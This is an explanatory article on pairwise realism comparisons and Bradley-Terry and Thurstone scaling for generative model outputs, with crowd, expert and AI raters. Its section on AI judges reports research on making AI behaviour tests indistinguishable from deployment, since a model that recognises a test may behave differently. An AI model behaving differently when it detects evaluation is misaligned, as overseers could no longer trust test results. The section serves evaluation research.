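# Pairwise realism judgements and Bradley-Terry or Thurstone scaling of generative model outputs, with crowd and expert raters

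## What pairwise judgements are and why generative models are evaluated with them

In a pairwise comparison, a person, called the rater, compares two items and chooses one in answer to a stated question. Researchers use these comparisons to evaluate generative models, the AI systems that produce text, images, sound and video. Both items may be generated, or one may be real, such as a photograph or a hospital scan. If the question is which item looks more real, the choice is a realism judgement. This differs from a preference, because a rater may like the less realistic picture better. Statistical models from psychometrics, the branch of psychology concerned with measurement, convert many such choices into scale values. Each item or generator gets one number, and the difference between two numbers predicts how often raters will choose one over the other.

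### Outputs without an answer key

A program can mark a multiplication because it has one right answer, but a generated image has no answer key. In *Finding the Subjective Truth*, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024) gave four image generators the prompt "A yellow colored giraffe". A program could count the giraffes and test for yellow, but many different pictures would pass, and deciding which is better would still take judgement. Text is also difficult to mark. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Chatbot Arena* that for many complex tasks a definitive correct answer is hard to establish and sometimes does not exist.

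When people give marks out of ten, one rater's seven may be another's five. Chiang and colleagues collect opinions from a very large public and saw no practical way to hold everyone to the same grading rubric, so they ask only which of two answers is better. Food scientists had come to a similar conclusion decades earlier. The statistician Ralph Bradley recommends paired comparisons wherever "no natural measuring scale is available", and adds a practical reason in *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982): people judge tastes, smells and colours more easily when they have few samples in front of them and their senses do not tire.

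Comparing also removes some of the effect of the rater's mood. A rater who feels generous will think better of both items, but much of that generosity cancels because the choice depends only on the difference between them. Comparison cannot give an absolute verdict, because one picture wins even if both are dreadful.

### From choices to a scale

Suppose a team wants to know which of three image generators, A, B and C, makes the most believable street scenes. It pairs outputs from A with B, A with C, and B with C. Thirty raters each see one pair from each combination and pick the picture that looks more like a photograph. The team counts the wins in a table, where each row shows how many times one generator beat each rival.

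| | over A | over B | over C | Total wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 20 | 24 | 44 of 60 | 73% |
| B | 10 | – | 20 | 30 of 60 | 50% |
| C | 6 | 10 | – | 16 of 60 | 27% |

The win rate, the share of its comparisons that a generator wins, is enough to rank the three generators here. It is a poor measure when generators face different opponents, because a mediocre generator compared only with weak ones will look strong. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem by fitting one scale value per generator so that the differences between values account for all the cells of the table together. Here the values are 0 for C, 0.69 for B and 1.39 for A, in units of log-odds. The zero point is arbitrary, so only the differences are meaningful. Each step of 0.69 corresponds to odds of two to one, which matches A's results against B and B's against C. The difference between A and C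 corresponds to odds of four to one, and A did beat C by 24 to 6. These figures are invented, and real data seldom fit the model so closely, but the size of the misfit is informative.

A scale can also be used to estimate results for pairs that nobody compared. Bradley gives the example of a taste test of four versions of one product, with 372 comparisons in all, but none between the third version and the fourth. Both were compared with the first and second versions, and the values fitted to those results imply that the third would beat the fourth about 62% of the time. Such estimates are useful because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of items, reaching 171 pairs for 19 items.

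### From handwriting to leaderboards

The psychologist Louis Thurstone developed the theory behind pairwise comparison in 1927. Psychophysicists, who study how sensations relate to physical quantities, had mostly studied how well people can tell apart stimuli of known size, such as weights. Thurstone instead tried to estimate unknown magnitudes from people's choices alone. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, he tested this on the seriousness of crimes. He gave 266 University of Chicago students all 171 pairs of 19 offences and told them to underline the more serious offence in each pair, guessing if they had to. For instance, 75.4% of them judged forgery to be worse than bootlegging. He converted each percentage into a distance, averaged the distances, and set the zero at vagrancy, which the students thought the least serious.

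Thurstone then checked the scale against the students' choices. It predicted that 83% would call seduction a worse offence than forgery, and 82% had done so, though a few other predictions were off by as much as 8 or 9 percentage points. Rape ranked highest on the scale, just above homicide, even though 56% of the students thought homicide worse when they compared the two directly. The scale also takes into account how the students compared each of these offences with the other seventeen. Thurstone tentatively attributed the discrepancy to unreliable data.

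Thurstone was more worried about applying his theory to a group. The theory described one person judging the same pair hundreds of times, with an impression that varies slightly each time, but his data held one judgement per pair from each of 266 people. He called the step from one person to many "a weak point in the argument". In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which sets out the general theory with examples including handwriting specimens and children's drawings, he thought the step was safe as long as the group is not "split in some curious way" over particular features of the items.

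The mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed what is now called the Bradley-Terry model in the same years, while working on how to rate chess players in tournaments. Few people noticed his work, and according to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, the field then lay mostly dormant for about 25 years, until Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their paper in 1952. They had taste tests in mind. In practice, their model and Thurstone's give very similar results.

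Serious use of the method in education began in the 1990s, when British researchers used it to compare the standards of school-leaving examinations set by different boards. Web-based systems later let teachers rank essays and design portfolios without a marking scheme, by picking the better of two.

Public leaderboards of AI models are the most visible current use of pairwise judgements. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and several partner universities opened Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed language models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes by January 2024 and over 3 million by April 2025 (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). The project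 is now a company, Arena, with more than 10 million evaluations. It has 100 million dollars in annualized revenue from selling detailed analyses to AI developers and other firms, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

Small gaps on such boards deserve little weight. In mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the general board with 1526 points, 4 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly round-up of the rankings, treats the two as tied because the gap is within the margin of error. It also warns against comparing scores across boards. A video model's points and a chat model's points come from separate sets of comparisons and have no common zero.

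### Crowds and experts

Researchers recruit crowd raters without regard to their training in the subject. They recruit expert raters for that training, for example radiologists to judge scans, lawyers to judge contracts, and designers to judge page layouts.

In the yellow giraffe study, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen of Rapidata, a company that sends short tasks to people through mobile apps, collected more than 2 million votes from 144,292 people in 145 countries, or about fifteen votes per person. They had four generators each make four images for each of 282 prompts. Pairing every image with the twelve from rival generators gave 96 pairs per prompt. They collected 26 votes on each pair for each of three questions: which image the rater prefers, which is more plausible to exist and has fewer odd-looking things in it, and which better matches the caption. A session of up to three preference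 or plausibility tasks took 12.5 seconds on average. To catch careless raters, the company imposed a five-second wait on anyone who answered too fast and mixed in test questions with an obvious answer.

They fitted the Bradley-Terry model to each question separately and made the four scores add up to 100.

| Generator | Preference | Plausibility | Match with caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1 | 29.86 | 29.61 | 27.36 |
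| DALL-E 3 | 24.17 | 22.92 | 26.76 |
| MidJourney | 23.98 | 23.37 | 24.48 |
| Stable Diffusion | 21.99 | 24.09 | 21.40 |

Stable Diffusion came last on preference but second on plausibility, so the same crowd ranked the same generators differently when the question changed. The gaps between generators are also smaller than they look. A generator's chance of beating a rival is its own score divided by the sum of both scores, so Flux.1, first on preference, would beat last-placed Stable Diffusion about 58 times in 100. On plausibility, Stable Diffusion would beat DALL-E 3 only 51 times in 100. Each such pairing received roughly 117,000 votes, which makes even that small lead hard to attribute to chance, provided the votes are independent. One known flaw in the scores is that a fault spoiled Stable Diffusion's images for 19 prompts. The company discovered this only after finishing the study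 and thought it too minor to change the results.

An expert panel often has fewer than fifty members, each of whom judges many pairs. Experts are scarce and expensive, and they take longer. Some panels are much smaller. Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper gives an example, which Bradley repeats, in which two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three different diets. Each judge compared each pair of diets five times. One judge chose the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the other chose it in seven. When the two judges' choices are pooled, the diets win 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, and a statistical test finds no difference between the diets. The judges had clear preferences, but they disagreed, so pooling their choices made them look nearly indifferent. Each judge on a panel of two supplies half the data, so one person's unusual taste affects the result far more than it would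 among 144,292 people.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of rater agreement is percent agreement, the share of jointly judged pairs on which two raters make the same choice. If two radiologists judge the same ten pairs and make the same choice on eight, their percent agreement is 80%. When choices divide evenly between the two options, raters would agree on about 50% of pairs by chance.

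The choices often do not divide evenly, and Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement. Suppose each of the ten pairs sets generator A against generator B, and the radiologists' twenty choices split ten and ten. Two choices drawn at random from the twenty would differ 53% of the time. The radiologists differed on 20% of the pairs, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.53, or 0.62. If they still agreed on 80% of the pairs but A received eighteen of the twenty choices, random draws would differ only 19% of the time, and alpha would fall to −0.06, slightly worse than chance.

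To check the quality of their public votes, Chiang and colleagues had two graduate students, whom they count as experts, re-judge a sample of past comparisons without knowing which models wrote the answers. The students checked facts and took three to five minutes per comparison. They agreed with the public on 72.8% to 83.1% of comparisons, depending on the student and the models, and with each other on 79.4% for one pair of models and 89.8% for another. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the public votes are of decent quality, and attribute most disagreements between the students to prompts with no single right answer.

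But one model, GPT-4-Turbo, won most of these contests. Against the much weaker Llama-2-13B, the public chose it 81.2% of the time and the first student 89.4%. Two people choosing at random at those rates would agree on about 75% of contests, ignoring ties, and the public and that student agreed on 72.8%. In the other three comparisons between public and student, agreement exceeded chance by about 5 to 12 points, which is real but much less than the raw percentages suggest.

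### What a single scale takes for granted

A table of wins yields a score for every generator, even when the scores are not meaningful. One set of scale values can describe a group's choices only if three conditions hold. First, all raters must share one scale, so that they differ only by chance and not because they hold stable, conflicting views of what is more real or better. Second, their choices must be transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Third, the judgements must be independent, so that once the scale values are known, the result of one comparison does not help predict the result of another, even when the same person makes both.

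## How a realism comparison is set up, and what the answer means

Researchers ask raters about realism in three ways, and a figure such as 55% means something different in each. They pair a real item with a generated one and ask which is real, pair two generated items and ask which looks more real, or show one item alone and ask whether it is real or fake.

| Design | Is there a right answer? | What a result of 50% means |
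|---|---|---|
| Real against generated | Yes | The rater picks the real item no more often than a coin would |
| Generated against generated | No | Raters favour neither generator |
| Single item, real or fake | Yes | The rater cannot tell, or gives nearly everyone the same answer |

When both items are generated, as in the plausibility votes on the yellow giraffe, raters' choices can only rank the generators, because no choice is right or wrong. If the pair includes a real item, or raters judge a single item of known origin, the researcher can count mistakes.

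Psychologists call the pair with one real item a two-alternative forced choice, because the rater has to name one of the two even when guessing. Some researchers use the term more loosely. In the "forced-choice task" in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, people sort single faces into real and synthetic. Percentages from the two kinds of task have to be read differently.

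### Proportion correct and the ROC curve

Suppose a rater's impression of how real each scan looks can be written as a number. Three real scans score 4, 7 and 9, and three generated ones score 3, 5 and 6. When shown one real and one generated scan, the rater picks the one with the higher number. The real scan wins seven of the nine possible pairs, so the proportion correct is 7/9, or 78%.

If the rater sees the scans one at a time, they need a cut-off and call every scan above it real. A strict rater with a cut-off of 6.5 accepts two of the three real scans and none of the generated ones. A laxer rater with a cut-off of 4.5 accepts the same two real scans plus two generated ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the results for every possible cut-off. It plots the share of real items accepted on the vertical axis against the share of generated items accepted on the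 horizontal axis. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a rater who separates the two kinds perfectly and 0.5 for one who cannot separate them at all.

In the example the area is also 7/9. Each generated scan accounts for a third of the horizontal axis, and the height of the curve over that third is the share of real scans that score above it. Those heights are 2/3, 2/3 and 1. Their average is the area, and it is also the share of all pairs that the real scan wins. The equality holds for any set of scores:

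AUC = probability that a random real item scores higher than a random generated one = proportion correct in forced choice

A forced choice therefore measures how well a rater can tell real from generated items without requiring a cut-off for calling an item fake. When raters judge items one at a time, the percentage correct also depends on how readily they say "fake". If half the items are real, a rater who calls everything real scores 50%, however well they can tell the two apart.

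Psychologists who use single items often report d′ (d-prime) to remove the effect of the rater's cut-off. It is the distance between the average impressions of real and generated items, in standard deviations, and 0 means no ability to tell them apart. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, 172 people classified 65.5% of faces correctly, with a d′ of 0.85, and 54.0% of voices, with a d′ of 0.20. If impressions follow a normal distribution with equal spread for both kinds, the proportion correct in pairs is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same people would then pick the real face in about 73% of pairs and the real voice in about 56%. The same ability gives higher scores on pairs because each pair provides two items' worth of evidence.

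### Why a fooled reader does not prove a perfect generator

A rater who gets 50% of forced choices right cannot tell the real items from the generated ones. *Observer-study-based approaches to quantitatively evaluate the realism of synthetic medical images* (Liu, Wolfe and colleagues, 2023) works out when a 50% score also means that the generator has reproduced the distribution of real images. The proof uses an "ideal observer", a calculation that requires the exact probability of every possible image among real scans and among synthetic ones. For each image in a pair, it divides the probability among real scans by the probability among synthetic ones, then picks the image with the higher ratio as the real one.

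No other rule can do better, because the ratio uses all the statistical information in the images. If the two distributions differ, some images are more common among real scans and others among synthetic ones, so choosing by the ratio will be correct for more than half the pairs. The ideal observer scores 50% only if the distributions match, so that the ratio is 1 for every image.

Liu and colleagues also derive how the score grows as the distributions move apart:

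AUC ≈ ½ + ½ erf(√(2D))

Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1, and D is the Bhattacharyya distance between the two distributions. Their overlap is the square root of the product of each image's two probabilities, summed over all images. The overlap is 1 when the distributions are identical, and D is its negative natural logarithm. The ideal observer would be right in about 58% of pairs at an overlap of 0.99 and about 74% at 0.90, so even a small mismatch is detectable in principle.

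Unlike the ideal observer, a human reader reduces a scan to an impression, which may leave out the feature that differs. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a simple program that computes one statistic per image and calls the image with the higher value real. If that statistic has the same distribution in both sets, the program scores 50%, however much the images differ in other ways. Similarly, suppose a generator draws convincing lung tumours but only small ones. A physician who sees one pair at a time has no reason to reject a small tumour and may well score 50%. The ideal observer would make use of the absence of large tumours, which would also cause problems when somebody trains a tumour-detection program on those scans.

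Liu and colleagues ran the comparison with human observers, using PET scans, which show where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. A physics-based simulation produced the synthetic scans. Five physicians and one physicist, with 7 to 40 years of experience, each judged 50 pairs of one real and one synthetic scan. They could adjust the contrast, and they gave a confidence level with each answer. Liu and colleagues have not applied the ideal observer to real scans, because nobody knows the probability of every possible scan.

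Three of the readers were right in 58% of pairs, one in 50% and two in 44%. Liu and colleagues report 164 correct answers out of 300 (55%), but the six individual scores add up to 156 (52%). Neither total is far enough from the 150 expected from guessing to rule it out. Each reader judged only 50 pairs, and pure guessers would mostly score between 36% and 64% on a test that short, so a reader with a slight ability would not stand out.

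The confidence ratings suggest that readers had some ability to identify the synthetic scans. Readers gave a confidence of 4 or higher to 71 of their correct answers and 34 of their wrong ones, so they were right 68% of the time at that level of confidence and 48% of the time otherwise. Liu and colleagues emphasise that most correct answers came with low confidence and a quarter of the wrong ones came with high confidence. But readers who were only guessing should be no more accurate when they felt confident, and 71 out of 105 is hard to explain by chance if the answers are independent. Some of the synthetic scans probably had a visible flaw.

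An ideal observer would score 58% at an overlap of 0.99. The three readers who scored 58% may have missed most of the difference, so their score doesn't show that the overlap was 0.99. Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting human results with their formula.

### Looking real and being real

"Which is real?" and "which looks more real?" are different questions, because raters can agree on which sample looks more real and still be wrong about which one is real.

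In *Evaluating clinical diversity and plausibility of synthetic capsule endoscopic images*, Vats, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) trained a generator on about 200,000 images from a capsule endoscope, a small camera that the patient swallows and that photographs the gut. Eight gastroenterology experts from Norway, India and England then judged whether single images were real or generated. They were right in 52.8% of more than a thousand judgements. Only one, who had 36 years of experience, did better than chance, with 58% correct on 262 images.

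If the others had been guessing blindly, they would have agreed only by chance. Most pairs of experts did agree only weakly, and Krippendorff's alpha for the whole group was 0.17 on the 50 images that all of them judged. But for two experts from the same institution it was 0.83, although each was right only slightly more than half the time. They evidently shared an idea of what a real image looks like, and it had little to do with which images were real. All eight experts judged one generated image to be real and one real image to be generated.

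Six of the experts also ranked 37 sets of four images from most to least realistic. Each set held two real images and two generated ones, though the experts did not know how many of each. On average, the experts put a generated image first in 63.5% of sets, compared with the 50% expected from random ranking.

The six experts behind that average differed widely. Two put a generated image first in 30 of the 37 sets, and another did so in 11. None of these results looks like guessing. The expert with 11 was the one who had beaten chance on single images. The two with 30 must also have been responding to some difference between the real and generated images, but they took it as a sign of realism. With such a spread among six people, the 63.5% is weak evidence that experts in general would favour the generated images.

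Generated images came first more often than chance, but they took both of the top two places in only 10.8% of rankings, compared with the 16.7% expected from random ranking. In many sets, one generated image must have beaten both real ones while the other lost to at least one of them. A generator can produce some images that look better than real ones and others that look worse, and a single percentage does not show this variation.

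Synthetic faces can fool people in the same way. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* compares super-recognizers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, with two groups of ordinary controls. The control groups identified only 30% and 31% of the synthetic faces, with a d′ close to −0.5. A negative d′ means they called real faces synthetic more often than they called synthetic faces synthetic. Super-recognizers identified 41%, with a d′ of 0.02, which is no better than chance. Under the same normal-distribution assumption, controls with a d′ of −0.5 would pick the real face in only about 36% of pairs.

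A rater who mistakes the fake face for the real one in 64% of pairs scores 36%, but separates the two kinds of face just as well as a rater who scores 64%. A score of 36% is therefore evidence that people can detect a difference. It is also a success for the generator if the aim is to find out whether the faces pass for real. Liu and colleagues advise caution when a reader scores far below 50%, because the reader is probably untrained, and that may often be true.

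A fake can look more real than a photograph, possibly because raters compare an image with what they expect a photograph to look like, and real photographs often don't match that expectation. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *TRIG*, point out that real pictures contain out-of-focus backgrounds, motion blur and grain. A rater who mistakes these imperfections for signs of a generator will reject genuine photographs.

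### Real items among the generators

Many studies mix the designs. They include real items as one more competitor, so only some pairs have a right answer. Xu and colleagues did this to check TRIG, a program that measures how realistic the texture of generated images is. They compared eight image generators and two separate sets of real photographs. A guided walkthrough first taught participants to judge texture and not content. In each trial, participants saw two images of the same kind of object from different sources, placed left and right at random. They chose the one with the more realistic surface texture, such as fur, skin, foliage or fabric, or answered "tie". Twenty-four people each completed one session of 200 comparisons, which gave 4,800 in total and a little over 100 for each of the 45 pairings of sources.

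Both sets of real photographs had clearly higher win rates than the eight generators, whose rates were near or below 50%, with overlapping margins of error. The generators' rates were low partly because win rates across a whole tournament must average 50%, so two strong competitors lower the average for the rest. If each real set had won 80% of its comparisons, the generators would have had to average 42.5%, however they compared with one another. A generator's win rate in a tournament with real photographs is therefore not comparable with its win rate in one without them.

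Participants preferred the generator DiT to the older StyleGAN-XL by 42 to 16, with 44 ties, and SiT-SDE to SoFlow by 27 to 18, with 38 ties. Xu and colleagues count both as consistent preferences, but two equally good generators would produce a split at least as uneven as 27 to 18 about a quarter of the time. The overall order was fairly stable, even though many of the gaps between neighbours were small. Xu and colleagues repeatedly divided the 24 participants into random halves and ranked the sources from each half separately. The two rankings had a median correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. From similar splits for the eight generators alone, they estimated the reliability of the full study's ranking at 0.94.

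Participants were asked about texture, but several said they sometimes judged content instead. When both images looked clearly fake and texture did not settle the choice, they relied on their impression of what the image showed. This happened mainly when the images came from two generators, since a real photograph usually had texture good enough to decide the choice.

An earlier study of text asked about realism directly, alongside two other questions. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, collected human judgements to test MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely generated text resembles human text. The nine sources of text were human writing and eight versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, covering four sizes and two ways of choosing the next word. They recruited 214 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and collected 90 comparisons for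 each of the 36 pairings. The workers read the opening of a web text and two continuations, then said which continuation was more interesting, which made more sense, and which was "more likely to be written by a human".

Pillutla and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry scores to each question separately.

| | Likely human | Interesting | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 47.3 | 25.5 | 43.2 |
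| Best GPT-2 version | 15.7 | 23.0 | 31.9 |
| Implied win rate of human text over that version | 58% | 51% | 53% |

Human text scored much higher than GPT-2 text when raters were asked which was more human-like, but the two scored nearly the same when raters were asked which was more interesting. Language models have improved so much since GPT-2 that these scores are out of date, but they still show how much the choice of question can affect the result.

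Two details of the set-up make the 58% harder to compare with a forced-choice score. First, Pillutla and colleagues told workers that one or both continuations came from an AI, so workers could not assume that a human text was present. Liu and colleagues' readers knew that exactly one scan was real and could find it by elimination. Second, Pillutla and colleagues asked workers to use ties for no more than one pair in ten and assigned each tie to one side at random, which pulls the percentages towards 50%. Xu and colleagues let participants choose ties freely and counted each as half a win for each side, which has the same effect on average.

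### When the judge is an AI

Researchers now also use language models to judge realism. These models can judge the same pair repeatedly, which makes presentation effects easy to study. One example comes from tests of AI behaviour. A model that recognises a test may behave differently from usual, so testers want the transcript of a test conversation to look like one from everyday use, known as deployment.

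Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measure realism with a "realism win rate". They show a language model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from deployment, and ask it to pick the real one. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks the test transcript. All the judges are models, so the figures do not show how human raters would behave.

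The win rate is the share of forced choices that the judge gets wrong. At 50%, the judge cannot tell tests from deployment. In March 2026 Kissane and colleagues reported that they had raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% by giving the program that writes the tests instructions, tool descriptions and code from actual use. This is equivalent to a fall in the judge's area under the ROC curve (AUC) from about 0.95 to 0.67. The averages cover 50 test transcripts, each compared with 25 deployment transcripts.

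Kissane and colleagues also tried a single-item design, in which the judge rated each transcript separately from 0 to 10. These ratings also indicated that the added material made the tests more realistic. But they clustered around a few values, and the judge sometimes confidently called a genuine transcript a test. The win rate varied more smoothly from one transcript to the next, which made it more useful for tracking improvements.

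The result of a comparison, however, depends on what an item is paired with. Kissane and colleagues also paired real deployment transcripts with each other, and conversations with harmful requests consistently lost to more ordinary ones. As with the endoscopy images, some real items did not fit the judge's idea of what real looks like. A test transcript will therefore seem more realistic if it is paired with odd conversations than with routine ones. Kissane and colleagues say that the win rate depends heavily on the deployment transcripts, of which they had only 25 to 30 in each set.

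The result also depends on the judge. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), two models from different companies, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, judged the same pairs of transcripts. The win rates and the ranking of the individual techniques for making tests more realistic differed between the judges, but a combination of two techniques came first under both.

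Achu Menon, working in a research mentorship programme, examined how the order of a pair affects the judgement. Menon compared ten test transcripts with ten deployment transcripts, in both orders and with three repeats of each. The judges were two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Both were more likely to call a test transcript real when it came second. With Sonnet 4.5 as judge, test transcripts had a win rate 30 to 43 percentage points higher when shown second than when shown first, depending on the type of test. With Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. In one pair, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that a transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but described it as genuine research work when it came second.

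This undermines the link between forced choice and the ROC curve. The link assumes that a rater's impression of each item does not depend on its position or the item next to it. If the impression changes with position, the proportion correct depends on the layout as well as the transcripts.

### What balancing the order repairs

The usual remedy for position bias is to show each item equally often in each position. Suppose a test transcript wins 20% of its pairs when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. A researcher who always put it second would report 60% and might conclude that it looks more realistic than the real transcripts, while one who always put it first would report 20%. If they showed every pair in both orders, both would get 40%, and they could compare two generators without position favouring either one. Random placement, as in Xu and colleagues' study, achieves the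 same on average, but with only a few dozen pairs, one generator can easily land in the favoured position more often by chance.

The balanced win rate of 40% still includes the effect of position. When order alone decides a pair, the test transcript wins once and loses once, so that pair enters the average as 50% whatever the transcript is like. In the example, position accounts for 20 points of the balanced win rate, which is half of the 40-point gap between positions. The transcript wins the other 20 points even from the worse position. In Menon's results, the balanced win rates were 28% to 45% with Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. By the same calculation, position accounts for 15 to 21 points with Sonnet 4.5 and about 4 points with Opus 4.5, so at least half of the small win rate under Opus 4.5 was due to position.

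Researchers can see this only if they keep the results for the two orders separate. *Judging the Judges*, by Shi, Ma and colleagues, proposes measures for this and applies them to 15 AI judges in more than 150,000 evaluations. Position consistency is how often a judge keeps the same choice after the order is swapped. Preference fairness is whether the judge favours one position when its choice does change. Repetition stability is how often the judge gives the same answer when the same comparison is repeated unchanged. Repetition stability is needed because an erratic judge will also change its choice after a swap, and researchers would wrongly attribute that change to position.

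Balancing also leaves open whether to trust paired comparisons or ratings of single items. Menon had the same judges rate each transcript alone from 0 to 10. Every test transcript had a lower average rating than every deployment transcript, so the ratings implied a 0% win rate for the tests. Even after balancing, the paired comparisons gave the tests a far higher win rate than that under Sonnet 4.5 and a somewhat higher one under Opus 4.5.

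Some of that disagreement may come from the way Menon converted ratings into a win rate. Averaging three ratings removes much of the noise, so when the averages are compared, a transcript that is consistently rated even slightly lower loses every time. A paired verdict is a single choice, which noise can reverse. Suppose one transcript averages 3 and another 6, and each rating varies with a standard deviation of 2. The weaker transcript would still get the higher rating in about one comparison in seven. Such noise could plausibly produce a win rate of a few per cent, but it is less likely to explain 45%. Menon thinks the judges recognise a test when they see it alone and become less sure when they also see a second transcript.

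The better design depends on what the researcher wants to predict. A model in use is given one conversation at a time, with no deployment transcript to compare it with. Menon leaves open which setting better captures the kind of awareness of being tested that matters most.

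## How choices become scale values: the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models

A single paired comparison records which item won but not by how much. Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model use inconsistency in the raters' choices to estimate the distance between items. If raters choose A over B in 70% of trials, the 30% that went to B indicate how close the two items are. When raters choose A every time, their choices don't show whether A is slightly or far ahead.

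### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

Thurstone assumed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. He spaced the scale so that one observer's impressions of an item follow a normal distribution. The mean of that distribution is the item's scale value, S, and its standard deviation, σ, is large for an ambiguous item.

When an observer compares A with B, A wins if its impression is the higher of the two. The difference between two normal impressions is also normal. Its average is S_A − S_B and its variance is σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B, where r is the correlation between the two impressions in the same judgement. The probability that A wins is the share of this distribution above zero:

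P(A beats B) = Φ( (S_A − S_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B) )

Researchers observe the percentage on the left and want the scale values on the right, so Thurstone wrote the law the other way round:

S_A − S_B = x_AB √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

Here x_AB is the observed percentage converted into standard deviations of the normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, 0.52 for 70% and 1.28 for 90%.

In this form the law has too many unknowns. If each pair had its own correlation, every new percentage would add an unknown. Thurstone therefore listed five cases with progressively stronger assumptions.

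| Case | Who judges | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| I | One observer, each pair many times | r is the same for every pair |
| II | Many observers, each pair once | Impressions are normal across the group |
| III | Either | r is zero |
| IV | Either | Spreads differ only a little |
| V | Either | Spreads are equal |

Even Case I needs at least five items. With five, setting one item's scale value to 0 and its spread to 1 leaves nine unknowns (four scale values, four spreads and r) to estimate from the ten pairs.

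For Case III, Thurstone considered two opposing effects on the correlation r. A rater's generous mood makes both items seem better, which makes r positive, while contrast makes r negative because a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse. He thought it safe to set r to zero for complex items such as handwriting. In Case V, a correlation that is the same for every pair leaves relative distances intact, because it scales all distances by the same factor. A correlation that varies between pairs distorts them. Suppose two image generators both draw hands badly. A rater who happens to notice hands will judge both more harshly, and this shared fluctuation cancels when the two are compared. Raters will then separate these generators more reliably than their scale values predict.

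Case V is the version that most researchers use. With equal spreads and no correlation, the square root becomes √2 σ:

S_A − S_B = 1.4142 x_AB σ

Thurstone recommended Case V, which assumes that all items have equal spreads, only for rough measurement, and he wanted that assumption tested experimentally first. His *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with unequal spreads. Item B has a spread 1.5 times that of A, and C has a spread 1.5 times that of B. B beats A in 71% of trials, and C beats B equally often. Case V therefore makes the two distances equal, although the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B. This error is hard to detect from the win rates, because the full law, with r at zero, has C beating A in about 85% of trials, and Case V predicts about 87%. Thurstone's later *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* describes a criterion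 for choosing between Case III and Case V.

Even a perfect fit would not prove that the spreads are equal. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) gives an example with three items whose impressions have variances of 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25 and are partly correlated. These items have the same win probabilities as three uncorrelated items with a variance of 1 each.

### One observer or many

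The normal curve is part of the definition of the scale in Case I, but becomes an assumption about people in Case II. Thurstone thought this assumption was probably safe for a group lifting weights, but less certain for a group judging handwriting or English composition. He still applied Case V to a group in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*.

A 70% preference for A can mean different things for one observer and for a group. If one observer chooses A in 70% of repeated trials, that observer is wavering. If 70% of a group choose A, every member may be wavering to the same degree, or 70% may firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B. One judgement per person cannot distinguish these possibilities, but showing people the same pair again can. Raters who each choose A with 70% probability would repeat their earlier choice only 58% of the time, while raters with firm views would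 always repeat it.

For a large crowd the difference may not matter, because another 1,000 people from the same population will again choose A about 700 times. It matters a great deal for three radiologists. They are interchangeable if they all waver alike, but if each has a firm view, the result depends on which three the researcher recruited.

A divided group can also distort the distances between items that everyone agrees on. Suppose half the raters see film grain as a sign of a real photograph and half see it as a flaw. They compare a grainy image, G, with two clean ones, B and C. These invented win rates follow Case V within each half.

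| | Raters who like grain | Raters who dislike grain | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| G over B | 96% | 1% | 49% |
| G over C | 99% | 4% | 51% |
| B over C | 70% | 70% | 70% |

B and C do almost equally well against G, so Case V predicts that B will beat C about 53% of the time. But both halves of the group choose B over C in 70% of trials. The strong disagreement over G obscures the difference between B and C, and a researcher who had compared each clean image only with G could not detect this.

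### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive strength, π. An item's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths:

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

If A has a strength of 7 and B a strength of 3, A wins 70% of the time. The scale value s is the natural logarithm of the strength, which gives the logistic form:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Cattelan writes both models as P = F(s_A − s_B), where P is the probability that A beats B. This gives Thurstone's Case V, with √2 σ as the unit, when F is the cumulative normal curve, and Bradley-Terry when F is the logistic curve. In Bradley-Terry, the difference s_A − s_B is therefore the log-odds that A beats B.

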